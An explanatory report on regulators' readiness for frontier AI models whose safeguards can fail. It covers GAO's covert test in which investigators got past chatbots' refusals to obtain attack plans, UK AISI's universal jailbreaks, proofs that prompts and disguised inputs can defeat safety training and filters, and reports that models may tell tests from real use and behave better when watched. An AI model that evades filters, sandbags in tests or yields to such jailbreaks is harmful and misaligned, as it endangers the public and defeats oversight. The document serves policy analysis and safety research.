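# Are regulators prepared for AI systems whose developers cannot reliably prevent harmful outputs?

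## What the question means and who the regulators are

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields and increasingly operate other software on a user's behalf. The developers are the small number of companies that train these models and decide when to release them. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test frontier models or enforce rules on their developers.

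The question combines the claim that developers cannot reliably prevent their models from producing harmful outputs with the claim that public authorities are not ready to oversee products with that defect.

Developers concede much of the first claim. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, published the results of covert tests in which its staff obtained attack-planning information from four widely used chatbots. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, called the products "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disputed parts of the method but told GAO that it designs its safeguards assuming that someone can defeat any single one of them. GAO's *Science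 & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already reported that no generative AI system then in use was immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place.

The second claim is more contested. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that recent American proposals assume a coherent regime under a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, but "No such regime exists." A committee of the British Parliament called the UK's legal framework "patchy and confused", according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, however, holds that the EU has sufficient tools against AI systems that escape control and points to a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). She answers for the institution she is assessing, so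 her assurance needs checking against what it does.

Either claim can hold without the other. No drug company can promise that a medicine will harm nobody, yet medicines regulators manage that uncertainty by demanding trial data, restricting uses and withdrawing products. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, drew this comparison when British regulators gave evidence to Parliament in February 2026. According to Shrivastava's *Speed to safety*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers aircraft regulation as the model, with audits before release and a power to block or reverse it. Conversely, even if developers could reliably prevent harmful outputs, a regulator without technical staff or access to their systems could not confirm it. GAO's tests are therefore informative about the four products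 but provide very little evidence about the public bodies that oversee them.

Reliable prevention here means keeping harmful outputs below a stated rate under stated conditions, including deliberate misuse. This is weaker than a guarantee, and whether a developer achieves it depends heavily on the conditions. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one ordinary request in a million. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, so one request from each would yield about 700 harmful answers a week. Now suppose someone is trying to get a harmful answer, and each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63 per cent after a thousand attempts. These rates are invented, but they show why a low failure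 rate means little unless the developer also states who is asking and how often.

### How a model produces an output, and where safeguards can fail

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers feed it text, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjust the weights to make the actual one more probable. After a huge number of repetitions, the model can take in any text and assign a probability to every possible next fragment. Software then picks one fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. This process doesn't check the answer against a list of permitted ones, so any safeguard against harmful text has to come from the training or from software around the model.

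Developers can first try to prevent harmful outputs by filtering harmful material out of the training text before training starts. Many developers told GAO in 2024 that their training text consists of information publicly available on the internet. Filtering is incomplete because there is so much text, and because knowledge that helps a bomb-maker overlaps with ordinary chemistry and engineering. Outsiders can also plant web pages in the hope that they will enter the training data and distort the model, a technique known as poisoning.

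The developer next trains the model further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, so that it will probably refuse dangerous requests. It can be less likely to refuse when a request looks unlike the examples. Its response also depends on what the user reveals. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told GAO that its models should refuse a request when the conversation points to an unlawful purpose, but may give the same facts in other circumstances. A user who hides their intent leaves the model without that evidence. Walsh thinks the technology cannot currently work out the motive behind a question.

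Developers also add filters, which are separate programs, often smaller models, that score the user's request or the draft answer and block it above some threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more dangerous text but also blocks legitimate requests from toxicologists and novelists. A filter also cannot track what a user later does with several harmless-looking answers. GAO's investigators assembled their attack plans by combining the chatbots' responses with outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

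With account monitoring, the developer looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations and suspends the user if it finds them. The suspension may come too late, and the user may open another account. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company in the GAO exercise suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safeguard or a malfunction.

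Developers combine these measures because several layers should stop more harmful requests than one. If three layers each stopped nine harmful requests in ten and failed independently, together they would let through one in a thousand. But their failures are probably related, because a disguise that gets a request past the refusal training may also get it past the filter. An outsider therefore cannot calculate the combined success rate from each layer's rate alone. If a developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, the filters and monitoring on its own servers do not cover the downloaded copies, and other people can train the refusals away.

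### Three kinds of failure

Some harmful output reaches people who never asked for it, such as a user who believes a model's confident but false answer about a medicine. Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development* reports that GAO interviewed eight companies for its 2024 assessment and found that developers recognise their models are not fully reliable, though they may not advertise this. Ordinary use involves no adversary, so a regulator can learn much from samples, complaints and error rates.

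Deliberate misuse is a different problem because the user is searching for the model's worst answer, so averages are misleading. One company reviewed more than 300 prompts that GAO had submitted and counted a third as refusals and another third as redirections towards something less harmful, but the investigators still got the outputs they wanted. An authority that wants to assess misuse has to attack the model or watch someone competent do so.

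The third kind is unauthorised action by an agent, an AI system that uses tools to do things such as run code or use websites. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Walsh explains that a chatbot can plan a holiday, while an agent could book it. Developers limit which files, accounts and network connections an agent can reach, but these limits fail if developers configure them wrongly or the agent finds a route that nobody closed. Text filters offer less protection because the agent may act before anyone reads its output. Unauthorised action can also happen before release. The Standard's *Anthropic co-founder renews call for robust regulation of frontier AI* mentions security incidents during testing that involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Rules that begin to apply only when a product goes on sale would not cover those incidents.

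Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI somewhat differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They count both ordinary errors and loss of control as malfunctions. Systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, fall outside the present question because no single output causes them. The categories overlap in both schemes. For example, a criminal who directs an agent to break into a network is misusing a model that also acts.

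### What it would mean to be prepared

Preparedness is an authority's ability to deal with such failures, and it comes down to five questions.

The authority needs access to the model, to incident records or to both to find out what a model does, and even that may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

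Preparedness depends partly on whether a regulator can judge what it finds. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured uplift, the advantage a user gains over someone working without the model. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but had not set out to make one. An authority deciding whether to restrict a product would need that comparison and people able to design it.

GAO cannot compel a change. It tested the chatbots as an ordinary user would, without the developers' knowledge, and published a report that contains no recommendations.

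Preparedness depends partly on whether a regulator can act in time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A regulator therefore needs some way to act on partial evidence and reverse its decisions later.

Is the regulator independent of developers and political pressure? It may depend on a company for access or recruits, or answer to a minister who wants a particular result.

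*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest published measure of regulators' preparedness. It assesses a country's laws, strategies, mandates and budgets together on 25 criteria, scoring each sub-criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified). The criterion for institutional capacity has four parts: a dedicated oversight body, its independence and authority, its resources and expertise, and its coordination with other agencies. Other criteria cover some of the remaining aspects of preparedness.

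| Question | Nearest items in the framework | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Find out | Compliance monitoring | Credits a monitoring procedure, whether or not it would expose a hidden capability |
| Judge | Resources and expertise | Credits funding and expertise that the policy promises |
| Compel | Independence and authority; enforcement mechanisms | Close match |
| Act in time | Emergency protocols; adaptive governance | Looks for plans and review processes, with no measure of response time |
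| Stay independent | Independence and authority | Puts independence and legal power into a single score |

That single score matters because a ministry can have strong powers and no independence, while an academic institute may be independent but have weak powers. None of the five questions is specifically about coordination, but a body that never learns what other bodies have found will do badly on the first and fourth.

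Two features of the framework limit what a high score would prove. First, Prabhakar and colleagues state that they assess policy on paper and do not estimate enforcement success. Second, their default weights give institutional capacity a sixth of a category worth 20 per cent, or about 3.3 per cent of the total, and give resources and expertise roughly 0.8 per cent. A country could therefore score very well overall even if nobody at its oversight body could understand an evaluation. The framework reports category and criterion results separately for this sort of reason.

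### The bodies

All the public bodies in this field are commonly called regulators, but only some of them can order a developer to do anything. One that can is the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law. It may request evaluations, issue warnings and impose fines, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). National market surveillance authorities in the member states check AI systems already on the market and can demand documents and fine companies, though *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that only eight of the 27 countries were on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026. In the United States, California and New York require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to state offices. Sector regulators apply existing law to AI within their own fields. Britain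 has at least 13 with some remit over AI, but the three that gave evidence in February 2026, including the communications regulator Ofcom, have no power to refuse or pre-approve a new AI product.

Two other bodies specialise in testing frontier models but cannot compel developers to cooperate. The American one is CAISSI, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, as MeriTalk reported at the time. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced its present name after President Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its mandate as voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary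 standards. The centre is also industry's primary point of contact in the government, an awkward role for an independent examiner. A June 2026 executive order on vetting advanced models also left participation voluntary, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the administration. Washington can compel developers in other ways. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models.

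The British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release. According to Mondaq, this was a first for a major model.

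## Why no developer can yet guarantee a model's outputs

UK AISI does not certify the models it tests. CFG's *Unexpected capabilities*, an article from a Brussels think tank, quotes the institute as conceding that evaluations alone are not sufficient and that it will not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'". The institute has good reason to be cautious, because tests cover a small sample of what users will ask, there is no accepted theory for generalizing from that sample to other requests, and researchers have proved that some common kinds of safeguard cannot stop every harmful output. All of this counts against a guarantee, meaning a promise about every output any user could obtain, but much less of it counts against reliable prevention, which is a weaker standard.

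### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a tester sends a model *n* independently chosen requests and sees no harmful answer. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983.

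A model that gives no harmful answers in ten thousand tests could therefore still have a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. For a service that handles a billion messages a day, that is up to 300,000 harmful answers daily. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tester cannot tell from these results. To lower the bound to one harmful answer a day, the tester would need three billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of the service's entire traffic.

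A persistent user is more likely to get a harmful answer than these averages suggest. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of producing one, 300 independent tries have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of producing at least one. By the same calculation, a tester needs 299 clean tests to rule out a 1 per cent rate. To keep the user's chance over 300 tries to 5 per cent, the developer has to reduce the rate per try to about 1 in 5,800, and demonstrating that rate takes some 17,500 clean tests. The tester therefore needs about 58 clean tests for every try that the safeguard has to withstand.

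Both calculations assume independent trials, but neither testers' prompts nor users' prompts are really independent. Test prompts usually come in families, with dozens of variants made from one template. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so each further test adds less information than the first. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With 25 variants per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 10,000 tests count as about 2,900 independent ones. The bound rises to roughly 1 in 1,000, or a million harmful answers a day. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide, but correlation within families certainly raises the bound.

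The 95 per cent figure shows how fast small chances accumulate, but it could be too high or too low for a particular user. An average of 1 per cent could mean that one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do, in which case somebody who repeats a single request 300 times will probably fail. A user who learns from each refusal, however, may need far fewer than 300 tries.

Real models lie between these cases. They pick each fragment of an answer partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports such lapses in every model tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta publishes, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single try gives the wrong verdict on about 7.5 per cent of prompts. Estimates of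 a prompt's failure rate stabilise only after about 20 to 50 samples, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). A tester limited to 10,000 tries can therefore test 10,000 requests once each, or a few hundred often enough to get stable estimates.

The bound also holds only for requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of dangerous prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. Real attacks may well be more like the test prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could confirm this. If models can distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, they may also behave better when tested.

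Tests are still worth running. Kaur, who works at the research lab of an API-security company, argues that critics of safety testing overlook how much a clean result establishes about common harms. The table gives the number of clean tests a regulator would need for two purposes, assuming the tests are independent. The last column assumes the regulator starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay.

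| Failure rate | Harmful answers a day at a billion messages | Clean tests that rule out this rate with 95% confidence | Clean tests that shift the odds a hundredfold towards a rate half as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

Seven of the eight published test suites that Kaur examined are large enough to rule out a 1 per cent rate, as in the first row. The largest has 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out the rate in the second row.

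Skilled testers can partly make up for running fewer tests. In a hypothetical example, an expert team gets past the safeguards in 90 per cent of its campaigns against unsafe models and in 10 per cent of those against acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as far for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. To learn a team's real success rates, an evaluator has to run the same campaign against a model already known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports that figure. Without it, an authority cannot work out how strongly a failed campaign by expert testers suggests that a model is acceptable.

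### The missing theory

Carmakers cannot test every possible crash either, but regulators learn a great deal from a few tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to physics. Engineers know how speed, acceleration and construction determine the outcome of a crash, so if a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, they can expect it to withstand one at any lower speed without testing each speed.

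Developers cannot infer from a language model's safe response to one request that it will respond safely to a less demanding one. Its answers depend on billions of learned correlations, and researchers do not know which features of a request matter, so they cannot rank requests by how demanding they are. A model may also pass a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, by learning accidental patterns in the questions, which becomes more likely when developers keep adjusting the model until it passes. When Stanovsky and colleagues changed only the formatting around 160 dangerous requests, the refusal scores of most of the 11 models they tested moved by at least five percentage points, though these models were small by frontier standards.

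They conclude that regulators cannot obtain scientific assurance of safety before release with present methods. They point out that the EU's AI Act calls for benchmarks and evaluations without specifying what measurement would be good enough. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) also criticizes the European and British approaches and the revoked American order of 2023 for relying to some degree on benchmark scores, which lose their meaning when test questions leak into the training data or when every model scores near the maximum.

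Stanovsky and colleagues accept that drugs and cars also cause harm that nobody predicted. But when a car or a drug causes an unexpected injury, they say, scientists correct a causal theory, and the correction improves the next test. Deep learning, the method behind all current language models, has no such theory to correct, so they argue that there is no basis for being certain "to any extent".

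That last step goes too far, because the rule of three requires only that future requests resemble the ones in the test, not that anyone know the mechanism. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades on clinical evidence while its mechanism remained uncertain. Both sides of this dispute cite thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. Stanovsky and colleagues use it to illustrate what happens when regulators approve a technology without adequate measurement. Kaur notes that medicine then kept its trials and learned to calculate how large a trial must be to support a given claim.

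The lack of theory matters most when conditions change, as they constantly do for a frontier model. New kinds of users arrive, the developer connects the model to new tools or replaces it with an updated version, and some people deliberately search for requests that the testers missed. Last month's test results are then weak evidence, and only an understanding of how the model works could show which of them still apply. Stanovsky and colleagues think gaining that understanding would take a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so their objection is based on present knowledge and could one day no longer apply.

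### What researchers have proved

Better knowledge of a model would not help if the available safeguards were incapable of doing the job. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a result of this kind about safety training. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

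Here P is the probability that the model assigns to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the text's probabilities under the bad and good sources, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but a model adapts its answer to the text so far, so every prompt changes the weights of both sources. The proof assumes that the sources remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. One sentence can multiply the odds of the bad source by about e^β, where β measures how distinguishable the sources are.

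Behaviour receives a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad source never scores above some negative number γ. The theorem is that for any α above zero, however small, and any margin ε, there exists a prompt that pushes the model's average score below γ + ε. The length of the prompt, in sentences, is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Reducing α, the bad source's weight, only slightly lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. If training reduces α a thousandfold, the attacker needs 6.9/β more sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimate β at between 5 and 20 for models in Meta's Llama family, which works out to about 0.3 to 1.4 more sentences.

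Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some common additions. If the developer places standing safety instructions before every conversation, the required prompt grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. Generating *n* draft answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds only (log *n*)/β sentences to the required prompt. In a conversation, the model's refusals push it back towards good behaviour, so the user has to supply more text in total. Wolf and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt before it misbehaves, since a limit on prompt length could then serve as a safeguard. They also suspect that standard safety training makes bad behaviour more distinguishable, raising β while it lowers α, which would cancel part of the gain.

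The theorem applies only if training leaves some of a behaviour in place, because removing it altogether would make α zero. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, therefore describes the theorem as a limit on methods that weaken bad behaviour without removing it. The theorem also assumes that the two sources remain distinguishable, which nobody can check by extracting them from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used specially trained copies of Llama 2 as stand-ins and found that prompts of the predicted kind worked within a few sentences, but they tested behaviours such as disagreeableness. Their scores apply to one sentence at a time, so a low score does not mean that the model would produce long, accurate and usable instructions for something dangerous. Their theory also leaves out separate filters, account suspensions and interventions in the model's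 internal workings while it runs.

The main theorem of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concerns filters that inspect the user's request. It shows that for any source of varied, innocent requests, there exist a language model and a source of harmful requests such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message quickly so that opening it requires a set amount of computation. The model has enough time to open the puzzle, but the faster filter does not. Developers normally want filters that run faster than the model, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need aligning.

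A second theorem covers filters that inspect the answer. For every model, there is another that runs about as fast and produces outputs that are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Both theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers accept.

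The main proof shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues admit that this model may behave in a contrived way, and they do not claim that any commercial model resembles it. They defend the result by analogy with cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial have later led to real losses, such as the more than 60 million dollars taken in a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain. The analogy justifies some caution about filters, but it is no basis for estimating how often a real one will fail. The theorem about answers also matters only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues observe that if anyone can easily judge whether an answer is harmful, building the filter is trivial. Filtering out a known recipe is much easier than deciding whether a complicated business plan would quietly exclude certain customers.

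Both theorems concern filters that have no access to the model's internals. They therefore limit an outside authority that can only send requests and read answers more than they limit a developer, who can examine the weights and watch the computation as it happens. Ball and colleagues also offer their results as a warning for the design of regulation.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) extends these results by combining the two safeguards. Training makes harmful outputs less probable without ruling them out, and a filter of limited power screens what remains. In the experiments, giving the filter more computation reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. The researchers identified harmful outputs by keywords, which can flag harmless text and miss harm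 expressed in other words, so the level at which the rate settled means little. The paper's theory supports the claim that such filters may fail to remove every harmful output, but does not prove that they must.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) applies the same style of reasoning to agents and the gatekeepers that approve their actions. A rulebook that cannot recognise every safe program could still approve many safe ones and reject all the dangerous ones, but it would also reject some harmless work. The paper also cites a 2025 article arguing that the underlying logical problem disappears for machines that are certain to halt.

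*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates a trade-off rather than an impossibility. For any given distance that training moves a model from its original behaviour, there is a maximum achievable score on safety or some other preference, and the simple method of generating several answers and keeping the best comes close to it. If this holds for frontier models, developers who want more safety will have to move their models further from the original, which may make them less useful. Engineers are used to trade-offs of this kind, and a regulator can ask a developer what balance it chose and why.

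### Guarantees and reliable prevention

One counterexample refutes a guarantee, and Wolf et al. and Ball et al. each prove that counterexamples exist under their assumptions. Neither group estimates how many real users will find one. A model that can be made to give harmful answers could still do so rarely enough that most regulators would accept it, as they accept aircraft and medicines that sometimes kill people.

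Layers of protection can also greatly reduce a user's chance of success even if no single layer is perfect. Suppose again that a user has a 1 per cent chance of success per try, and that the developer's monitoring has a 5 per cent chance of catching each failed try and then suspends the account. The chance of success before suspension is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 per cent, compared with 95 per cent over 300 unmonitored tries. A user who can keep opening new accounts gets back to 95 per cent after about sixteen of them. The monitoring's value therefore depends heavily on how difficult it is to open an account, which a regulator can check without understanding the model. The rates are invented and the independence assumption is as doubtful here as before, but the example shows that a system's safety depends on more than whether someone can break it.

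This reply works best for harms that are fairly common and individually limited, such as false medical claims or abusive text. For these, a developer can state a rate, an authority can check it with a few thousand well-chosen tests, and user complaints will show whether the tests were representative. The reply is much weaker for harms so severe that a single case would be intolerable. At a billion messages a day, one harmful answer a year is a rate of about 1 in 365 billion, which no testing programme could confirm. Kaur calculates that if the rate in question is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 tests without a harmful output would not halve the odds that the model is unacceptable.

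For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that authorities stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence, which could include studies of a model's internal workings, trials that measure uplift, and structured expert judgement. Kaur has not worked out how much authorities could rely on any of these, and suspects that each will need its own mathematics.

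## Tests of whether safeguards hold

Most of the public evidence on how well safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to break them comes from two government bodies, GAO and UK AISI. Their testers keep adjusting their approach until they get a harmful answer or give up, rather than only working through a fixed list of prompts, as a benchmark does. A success proves that the safeguards can fail and gives some idea of the effort required, but it is very little evidence of how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

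GAO attacked the products that were publicly available in spring 2026. UK AISI sometimes attacks a model with its safeguards running, and sometimes has the developer's filters switched off to see what the underlying model will do. Results with the filters off are easy to misread because the public cannot buy the model in that state.

### GAO's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO to examine malicious uses of commercial AI. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November. GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 according to survey and web traffic data. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* identifies the versions as the GPT-5 series, Claude 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4. With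 expert advice, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid intended to damage the economy, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. The published results call the platforms A to D, so readers cannot tell which product gave which answers.

All four platforms resisted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got past these safeguards using techniques that GAO describes as common, and obtained a plan from each platform in under 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that the explosive devices would work.

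GAO called the plans "largely viable", which allows for some mistakes. Walsh said the two platforms in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations", meaning invented facts. This seems to conflict with an IBTimes UK report that one proposed date did not match a scheduled event, since only those two platforms proposed exact dates. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions. GAO modified some checks for safety and did not try every instruction. It assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack but did not determine whether an attack would succeed.

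FedScoop quotes Walsh as concluding that the products are "not fully in the control" of their companies. Getting the information once from each platform is enough to support that conclusion. Each product refused some of the requests, so its developer evidently meant it to refuse such help, but each still supplied the information.

Anthropic objected that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed on both points, according to MeriTalk. The results still show that all four products can fail, but these limitations restrict what else a regulator can conclude. If GAO's work on each platform counts as one campaign, a success rate below 5 per cent would produce a success on the first attempt less than 5 per cent of the time. A regulator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that investigators of similar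 skill working on a similar topic would succeed at least 5 per cent of the time. The true rate could be as high as 100 per cent, so a weak product and a fairly strong one could both have produced GAO's result.

Anthropic complained that GAO did not measure how much more the models helped than an ordinary internet search, which GAO had not set out to do. The comparison matters because a chatbot adds little danger if a search engine yields the same plan in the same time. UK AISI has made a comparison of this kind in biology. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), people without expertise who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the model group would have.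 The result does not apply to bombs or substations, where the published information and the practical obstacles are different. It does show that a public body can make such a comparison, and that in at least one dangerous field the models helped more than a search did.

OpenAI argued that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO pointed to its description of the method and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information usable in an attack. OpenAI's objection has some force, since the investigators did fill gaps from other sources and their own experience.

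Outsiders cannot check GAO's findings, because GAO withheld the prompts and techniques it used. Anthropic does not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, but it said it could not verify the findings. Scripps News reports that the company asked for any further details that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason not to publish instructions for defeating safeguards, but an authority with only the public report cannot repeat the test or act against a particular product.

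All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI gave the most specific evidence. It reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. Astra generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. OpenAI had judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and Astra refused the requests behind all three.

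Nobody outside OpenAI has verified the replay, and its design favours the newer model, Astra. GAO's investigators chose their requests to get past an older product, and the replay sends those same requests however Astra responds. Someone attacking Astra would see its refusals and change approach, as the investigators did in the spring. The replay shows that Astra resists last spring's attack, but a new attempt by GAO would be much more informative.

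By OpenAI's count, three of the 325 responses in the original test were harmful. That is less than 1 per cent, yet GAO concluded that ChatGPT had given usable help. Either OpenAI and GAO disagree about which answers were harmful, or a few harmful answers were enough. In both cases, a high refusal rate would have been a poor guide to whether ChatGPT gave usable help.

SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently according to risk, and that it considered GAO's paid American accounts lower risk than free or foreign ones. Users with other accounts may therefore face stricter moderation. But a paid American account is not hard to obtain, and a regulator would want to know how much the company relaxes its moderation for such accounts.

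### How long safeguards withstand experts

UK AISI's red team, the staff who attack models to find weaknesses, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. It mainly looks for what it calls universal jailbreaks, methods that override the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. UK AISI has found one in every system it has tested.

The time needed to break safeguards has risen sharply for some models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to break for certain categories of request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. This is the best independent evidence that safeguards have improved, because UK AISI's own staff carried out the attacks.

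The improvement in safeguards is narrow, however. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's red-team lead, reports that one model withstood attack for about five hours when testers wanted help with biological misuse, but for about ten minutes when they wanted other harmful content. The speaker attributes the difference to developers' deliberate investment in safeguards for a small set of subjects. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. Developers have to invest in protection for each subject separately, and GAO observed in 2025 that the industry's incentives mainly reward better performance. A regulator can therefore learn little from a figure such as "five hours" without knowing which category of harm was tested.

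More recent results do not suggest that the problem is close to solved. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May the red team got through the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The 2025 report gave a similar figure of "several hours", but for a different kind of harm and probably different models, so the two figures do not show a trend.

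A safeguard that takes professional attackers a few hours to break will probably deter casual users, and it gives account monitoring more failed attempts to detect. It will not stop a funded team, and it protects nobody once an expert shares a working method with unskilled people, at least until the developer fixes the flaw. GAO's auditors took up to twelve hours per platform, but this does not show that they are nearly as good as specialists, because they wanted one complete plan and UK AISI wanted a general method.

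UK AISI reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including new routes to a universal jailbreak, and led to fixes. A competent public tester can therefore be useful even without legal powers, but only if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can change it. For models whose weights anyone can download, the institute examined the filtering of training data. In October 2026 it reported that filtering worked well in protein models and left other abilities largely unaffected, but that the protection might not last if someone else trained the model further.

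### Agents with the filters switched off

In its tests of hacking by agents, UK AISI routinely gave the agents open internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The aim is to find the most that a model can do, which a filter would hide.

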